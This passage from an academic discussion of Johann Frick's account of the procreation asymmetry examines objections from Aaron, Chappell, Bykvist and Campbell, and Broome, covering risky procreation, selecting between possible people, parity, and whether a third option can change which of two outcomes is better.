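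Frick therefore allows that a miserable person can give us a reason against creating them even if they never exist. He then has to explain why reasons to give people happiness depend on their actual existence when reasons to spare them misery do not. Bykvist and Campbell think he offers no explanation. They conclude that his appeal to normative standards also fails, since he concedes that such standards would beg the question without independent support.

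This is close to Chappell's complaint that Frick considers reasons against worlds but not reasons for them. Frick could again reply that neglecting a supposed reason to create a happy child leaves nobody suffering. But that reply works only if neglecting a reason concerning someone's well-being must always leave somebody badly off, or worse off than they could have been. People who think we should create happy lives reject that assumption.

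The oxygen mask example shows that some standards can only count against an outcome, so Frick has not invented this structure just for procreation. But needing oxygen and getting it is no better for you than not needing it, as with the promises that Aaron discussed, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. We therefore need a separate argument that the standard of well-being works like the need for oxygen.

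### What if misery is only a risk?

Rule 2 applies only if the child's misery would be unavoidable, and few prospective parents know that it would be. Suppose a couple's child would have a 99% chance of a life at level 80 and a 1% chance of a life at level −80. Rule 2 gives the couple no reason against having the child, because the life would not unavoidably be miserable. That may sound right, but the rule would also give them no reason against it if the chance of a life at level −80 were 99%. Aaron notes that the asymmetry should arguably hold whenever misery is foreseeable, and Frick's statement of it uses the word "foreseeably".

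A natural repair would be to let the reason against having a child grow with the probability and severity of misery. In the 99% case, the risk of misery would then weigh 0.8 units (1% of 80) against having the child. A totalist would set this against 79.2 units of expected happiness and conclude that the couple have a strong reason to have the child. But if happiness gives no reason to create anyone, the child's expected happiness cannot outweigh the 0.8. Since every child has some chance of a miserable life, we seem to have a reason against having any children.

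Anti-natalism is the view that having children is wrong unless something else justifies it. Nebel, who defends a related asymmetry about what is better or worse for a person, must also answer the objection that his view leads to anti-natalism. Frick replies to several anti-natalist arguments in the third chapter of his dissertation.

One of these arguments doesn't depend on risk. Every life contains some pain, so if pain counts against creating a life and pleasure doesn't count in favour, the balance of reasons is against creating even a wonderful life. Frick responds with the example of a professional tennis player invited to play an amateur. Losing would humiliate him and winning would bring him no glory. He will certainly lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse if he will win the match. Similarly, the good things in a life can cancel the force of the bad things without being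 reasons to create the life.

McMahan had called it "strikingly ad hoc" to say that good things only cancel reasons against creating a person, when for people who already exist they also provide reasons of their own. Frick answers that this difference follows from his explanation of the asymmetry, so his answer is only as strong as that explanation. The tennis example does show, however, that the asymmetry doesn't commit us to counting pains one by one, since the Threshold Requirement applies to a life as a whole.

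Seana Shiffrin argues that procreation is morally problematic because it imposes harms on people without their consent in order to give them benefits they did not need. She imagines a rich man who drops gold cubes worth $5 million each on a neighbouring island. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, but the rich man still seems to have done something wrong. By contrast, we may break an unconscious driver's arm to pull her from a car that is about to explode.

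Shiffrin thinks the difference is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm. Frick suggests the difference is that the islander could have been asked for consent and the driver could not. He imagines a distant doctor who amputates your hand by remote control, without your consent, to save your leg. This prevents a greater harm but still seems wrong. Nobody can consent to being created, so in this respect procreation is more like the rescue. Frick also thinks that parents mostly expose children to harm rather than impose it on them, as when they send them to school, where other children may bully them.

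Frick addresses the risk of creating a miserable person directly, but not by extending Rule 2. He notes that most parents have children because they want a family, not because they think morality requires it. That desire gives them a reason to have a child, but it does not show that they may impose the risk. He thinks whether they may do so depends on who bears the risk, and he distinguishes two kinds of genetic condition that could make a life miserable.

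An "N-condition" is one that the same person might not have had. If the 1% risk is of an N-condition, the couple's child had a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of a bad one. Even if the child is unlucky, the parents can justify their choice to the child as a gamble very much in the child's favour. In this case, the chance of happiness makes it permissible to have the child but is not a reason to do so, much as winning points can remove the professional's reason not to play.

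A "C-condition" is a condition that the person could not have existed without. Frick imagines that for every 999 sperm that would produce a happy child, one would produce a miserable child. The parents of a miserable child cannot say that this child had a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good life, because this child could only have been miserable and the happy lives would have been other children's.

Frick deals with C-conditions using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is permissible if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. He argues that we already accept some risks to people who can only lose by them. For example, a passing delivery van could hit a pedestrian who gains nothing from it. If the van misses, the pedestrian stays alive, but that is not a benefit the driver has provided. Frick concludes that it makes no important difference that a child with a C-condition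 would otherwise not have existed. He then discounts each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A tiny chance of a miserable life gives a child only a weak complaint against a principle that permits procreation, whereas a ban would impose a large and certain burden on people who want children.

This reply makes it plausible that having children is usually permissible, but it has two problems. First, Frick discounts each possible child's complaint separately, so the complaints stay weak however many miserable children there will be. At his rate of one in 1,000, a million births would produce about 1,000 miserable children. Second, with C-conditions, only the parents' interests can justify the risk, because the happiness of the other 999 possible children gives no reason to take it. A principle that allowed people to have children only if they wanted them very much would prevent some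 miserable lives and place little burden on people who were nearly indifferent. It is hard to see how Frick could reject that principle without giving some weight to the happy lives it would also prevent.

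## How does the account choose between possible people?

The Threshold Requirement does not explain why a woman should give her child a life at level 80 instead of level 40. Both lives are worth living, so she complies either way. To explain the preference for 80, Frick argues that an outcome can meet a normative standard to a greater or lesser degree, rather than simply pass or fail it.

### Better and worse ways to meet a standard

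Suppose you promise to pick up a friend from the station at noon. You break the promise if you turn up two hours late, but if you are only two minutes late, you have arguably kept it, though less well than if you had been on time.

The same is true of oxygen masks. A climber could survive on Everest with the kind of mask Edmund Hillary had in 1953, so having only that mask is no reason to stay at home. But a climber who can choose between that mask and a modern one has a reason to take the modern one if she climbs, though having the better mask gives her no reason to climb.

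You can keep a promise completely, but for any happy life we can imagine a happier one, so Frick treats the standard of well-being as having no upper limit. His Maximization Requirement, lightly reworded, is that when I can create X with a life worth living at either of two levels of well-being, I have a contrastive reason to choose the higher level, if I am to create X at all.

In the Same-Person Case, this gives the woman a reason to choose X at 80 rather than X at 40. It does not imply that anyone has a reason to create X at 80 rather than create nobody, because a reason to do one thing rather than another need not be a reason to do it rather than nothing. Frick allows that the reason may weaken as the child becomes better off, so that going from 80 to 120 matters less than going from 40 to 80, but he thinks some reason always remains.

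### From one person to two

The Maximization Requirement does not cover the Non-Identity Case, where the woman chooses between X at 40 and Y at 80. X's existence would ground one standard and Y's would ground another, so she is not choosing how well to meet a single standard. Frick therefore adds the Selection Requirement. Under this requirement, when I can create either of two people whose lives would both be worth living, I have a contrastive reason to create the one whose life would be better, if I create anyone at all.

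This differs from a choice between giving one existing person a benefit of 40 and giving another a benefit of 80. You have a reason to give each benefit, and the reason to give the larger one is stronger. If the larger benefit became impossible, you would still have a reason to give the smaller one. But if Y became impossible, the woman would have no reason either to create X or not to create X.

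Frick does not think the woman wrongs X by creating X instead of Y. If creating X were wrong because of what it did to X, it would presumably also be wrong when the only alternative was to create nobody. So he needs a reason to choose Y that does not depend on a complaint from X, and he must find it within a theory that bases our reasons on particular people.

Frick offers two grounds for choosing between possible people. One is a general rule he calls the Principle of Standard Selection. If two outcomes involve different standards of the same kind, and all else is equal, we have a contrastive reason to choose the outcome that meets its standard to the higher degree. Suppose you can make a promise to A that you will keep well enough, or the same kind of promise to B that you will keep perfectly. Frick thinks you have a reason to make the promise to B rather than to A, although you have no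 reason to make either promise rather than none.

The other ground is that if we create someone, we have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible in absolute terms. If a congenital illness leaves the person with a mediocre life, we have reason to regret this for the person's own sake, even if nobody could have done anything about it. By creating Y, the woman therefore brings the world closer to how she would ideally want it to be.

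This second argument may prove too much. If the woman creates nobody, there is no mediocre life to regret, so she might seem to have a reason to prefer creating nobody to creating X, or even to creating Y, whose life could also have been better. Frick rejects both conclusions, so he has to say that these regrets matter only when we compare outcomes in which we create someone. But the Principle of Standard Selection already includes that restriction, so the argument from regret gives it little independent support.

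The restriction matters because a theory may tell us to avoid creating good lives on the grounds that they could have been better. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) call this the Problem of Improvable Life Avoidance. They prove that any theory based on avoiding harm implies at least one of four things: a worse form of this problem, an absurd form of sadism, permission to allow unlimited harm, or moral dilemmas. They also doubt that any other kind of theory can support the asymmetry and avoid all four. Frick's requirements avoid the basic problem because a mediocre life counts against creating X only in comparison with creating someone happier.

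### The two workers

Aaron describes an example about employment that Frick uses in the 2020 paper to support the general principle. You can hire one of two people at the same cost. Both would receive adequate pay, but one lives in a country with high income tax and would keep only a small fraction of it. Frick thinks you should hire the one who would keep more, although the fact that you would pay someone adequately is no reason to hire anybody.

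Frick asks us to assume that either choice would do the same amount of good. Otherwise, we could explain the preference by saying the money does more good for one worker than for the other. A totalist would accept that explanation, so the example would not support a principle about standards.

Aaron argues that the preference disappears once we really hold the amount of good fixed. We may favour the worker who keeps more because we dislike the greedy tax system, or because we would rather our money went to someone we know about than to strangers who benefit from taxes. To remove these distractions, he offers another case, in which you need a graphic designer for a single project. One designer would keep $4,000 of your payment and the other $5,000, both clearly adequate amounts. Both would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's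 because of an import tax. Otherwise, money buys the same amount in both countries.

Each designer would end up with the computer and $2,000. Aaron reports that, in his experience, people think it does not matter which one you hire. But if higher pay better meets the standard of adequate pay, Frick's principle implies that you have a reason to hire the second designer. This case therefore counts against the principle, which Frick supported with cases of the same kind.

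Aaron considers three replies. One is that $1,000 is too small a difference to matter, but he says the intuition stays the same with larger sums. Another is that once a claim is clearly satisfied, nothing can satisfy it more. This would answer the counterexample, but it would also mean that Y's life at 80 satisfies a claim to a happy life no better than X's life at 40 does. Finally, Frick could say that only claims to adequate pay work this way. The designers' case would then not be a counterexample, but the workers' case would no longer support the principle either, and Frick would need a different example. Aaron thinks his criticism applies equally to promises that we keep to different degrees. He concludes that the principle is ad hoc even if it is not false.

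Frick could also say that whether pay is adequate depends on what the worker can do with it. The designers' pay would then be equally adequate, and the principle would not favour either of them. But this makes it harder to find a case in which meeting a standard to a higher degree matters even though it does no more good. Well-being cannot provide such a case, because a life meets the standard to a higher degree by being better for the person who lives it. A totalist can explain our preference for Y just as easily. Aaron's objection therefore weakens Frick's claim that the Selection Requirement belongs to a wider pattern, though it does not show that we should be indifferent between X and Y.

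### Whose scale should we use?

Chappell raises a separate problem about comparing different people's standards. Suppose X would have a lifetime wellbeing of 40, the most that X's genetic condition allows, and anyone born without the condition would be someone else. Y would have a lifetime wellbeing of 80 but could have reached 100. If we measure each life against that person's own capacity, X's life meets its standard completely and Y's only 80% of the way. The Selection Requirement would then imply that we should create X. If we applied the same idea to animals, we might have to prefer creating worms that live as well as worms can to creating people whose lives fall slightly short of the best possible human life.

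Frick's text supports a different reading. He says that we should want a person's life to go well "in an absolute sense", and that a mediocre life is regrettable even if it could not, in practice, have gone better. On this reading, we compare 40 with 80 on a single scale and create Y.

Chappell doubts that a single scale fits a theory based on particular individuals. A happy chicken lacks much that makes human lives good, but we have no reason to regret this for the chicken's sake. If each individual has a separate standard, it seems more natural that we cannot compare how well different individuals meet their standards. Ranking all individuals on one scale seems to treat their standards as interchangeable, which is close to the fault Frick found in totalism. Chappell suggests that Frick could limit the requirement to cases where one scale naturally applies, which would still solve some non-identity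 cases.

That limit would do little damage to Frick's account in ordinary cases involving two human children. Parents can regret a child's painful illness for the child's sake without comparing the child to anyone else. It is harder to regret a condition for X's sake if X could not have existed without it. Frick says that a life may be regrettable even if it goes as well as it practically could, but he has not clearly shown that this extends to limits that nobody could remove without replacing the person.

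### Nobody, X or Y

Now suppose that the woman has three options: to create nobody, X at 40 or Y at 80. Her options seem to lead to a contradiction. If there is no reason to create a happy person, it is natural to think that creating one is exactly as good as creating nobody. But then:

1. Creating X is exactly as good as creating nobody.
2. Creating nobody is exactly as good as creating Y.
3. So creating X is exactly as good as creating Y.

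The conclusion is false, because creating Y is better. The argument comes from Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005), though his version has one extra person who could live at either of two levels of well-being. There, the higher level is plainly better, since it is better for the extra person and equally good for everyone else. The argument about X and Y also needs the claim that creating a happier person is better than creating a less happy one, even if they are different people. Frick accepts this claim and thinks denying it would be absurd. Broome concludes that if "neutral" means "equally good", adding a person can be neutral at no more than one level of well-being.

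Contrastive reasons do not lead to this contradiction. The woman has a reason to create Y rather than X, but no reason to prefer creating either to creating nobody, or the reverse. Having no reason to prefer one option to another does not make the two exactly equal, so we cannot infer that she has no reason to prefer Y to X. Broome allows that the idea of neutrality may be defensible as a claim about what we ought to do.

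But Frick also has to explain how the three outcomes compare in value. He thinks that if one outcome is better than another, we must have some reason to choose it, because otherwise it is unclear what "better" could mean. So if we have no reason to create a happy person, creating one does not make the world better.

Placing the outcomes on a single scale and ranking creating nobody higher would not help. Creating nobody would have to rank at least as high as creating Y at 80, and so above creating X at 40. But the no-reason claim also applies to lives at 160 or 1,000. If there is no limit to how good creating a happy life can be, creating nobody has no place on the scale. If there is a limit, creating nobody would have to be better than creating even the happiest person.

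Frick's solution, in the second chapter of his dissertation, is to derive claims about value from claims about reasons. On his "biconditional buck-passing view", one available outcome is better than another if and only if we would have overall reason to bring it about rather than the other if we knew all the relevant facts, and it is better because we would have that reason. The view adapts Scanlon's, on which to call something good is to say that its other properties give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways.

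Frick then says that creating nobody is "on a par" with creating X and with creating Y. Two things are on a par if neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, even a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Shakespeare and Bach may be on a par as artists. If Shakespeare had been a slightly worse writer, he would not necessarily have been a lesser artist than Bach. Similarly, if Y's life improved from 80 to 90, we would still have no reason to create Y rather than nobody.

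| Comparison | Reason to prefer one? | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody or X at 40 | No | Neither; they are on a par |
| Nobody or Y at 80 | No | Neither; they are on a par |
| X at 40 or Y at 80 | Yes, Y | Y |

These verdicts are consistent, because two things can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. Frick does not need to say that the option of creating Y makes creating X worse than creating nobody, a claim he thinks would be too harsh. A woman who creates X when she could have created Y is open to criticism, but a woman who creates nobody is not.

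### Can a third option change which of two outcomes is better?

Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, accepts that this kind of reply answers the three-option argument, but thinks it leads to another problem. The figures and names here are added for illustration. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

- **Alone:** A man has a life at 80, and the woman never exists.
- **Unequal:** The man has a life at 80, and the woman has a life at 40.
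- **Shared:** The man has a life at 70, and the woman has a life at 60.

If adding a happy person is neutral, Unequal is not worse than Alone. Shared is better than Unequal, since it has a higher total and is more equal. It seems to follow that Shared is not worse than Alone. But Shared differs from Alone in one bad way, the man's loss, and one neutral way, the woman's existence, so it should be worse overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to the man.

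Frick uses a similar argument against people who appeal to parity merely because two populations differ in size. His own view avoids the problem only if he rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better whatever other outcomes are available.

On Frick's reasoning, if Alone and Unequal are the only options, Unequal is not worse than Alone, because a life at 40 is the best the woman could have. If Shared is also available, leaving her at 40 is an avoidable injustice, which makes Unequal worse than Alone. The ranking from best to worst is then Alone, Shared, Unequal. X's case is different because X could not have had Y's life at 80.

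Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox has the same structure. It compares a very happy population (A), the same people plus an equal number of less happy people (A+), and a population the same size as A+ in which happiness is more equal and higher on average (B). Frick holds that A+ is not worse than A when they are the only options, but when all three are available, A is better than B and B is better than A+.

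Parfit (1996) provides a precedent for this. He discusses a woman who could have a child with a handicap, which would be wrong if she could have had the same child without it. Parfit argues that the wrongness could make this choice worse than another that remained permissible, although it might not have been worse otherwise. This raises the question of whether Frick's verdict, that a moderately happy life is on a par with no new life even when a very happy life is possible, still holds if the same child could have had the happier life. Frick does not say, but that child would have a complaint that X does not have.

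If we reject independence, we can no longer tell which of two outcomes is better just by comparing them, because the answer may depend on a third outcome that never happens. Parfit thought this was impossible. We also can no longer combine our judgements about pairs of outcomes into one ranking. Taken two at a time, Alone is better than Shared and Shared is better than Unequal, but Alone is not better than Unequal. Frick considers this harmless because the judgements concern different choices, so they never conflict within a single choice.

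He also argues that our reasons often depend on what other options we have. In an example from Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a bystander, Peter, in front of it, which would paralyse him. Many people think you should not. Now suppose you could also permissibly redirect the trolley so that it kills Peter instead of the five, and you would do this if you did not throw him. Throwing Peter would then save the five and leave him paralysed rather than dead, so it may be what you have most reason to do, even though the only change is an added option that you do not take.

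This is a good argument that our reasons can depend on our options. It extends to value only if we accept Frick's view that value depends on reasons, and he admits that his defence of that view is too brief for such a major claim. He also counts the act that brings about an outcome as part of the outcome, whereas Broome wants to know how good the resulting state of affairs is, whatever caused it. If the woman came to exist at level 40 by an accident that nobody could have influenced, we could not use Frick's definition to judge whether the world was better or worse for it, because the definition covers only outcomes that someone can choose between.
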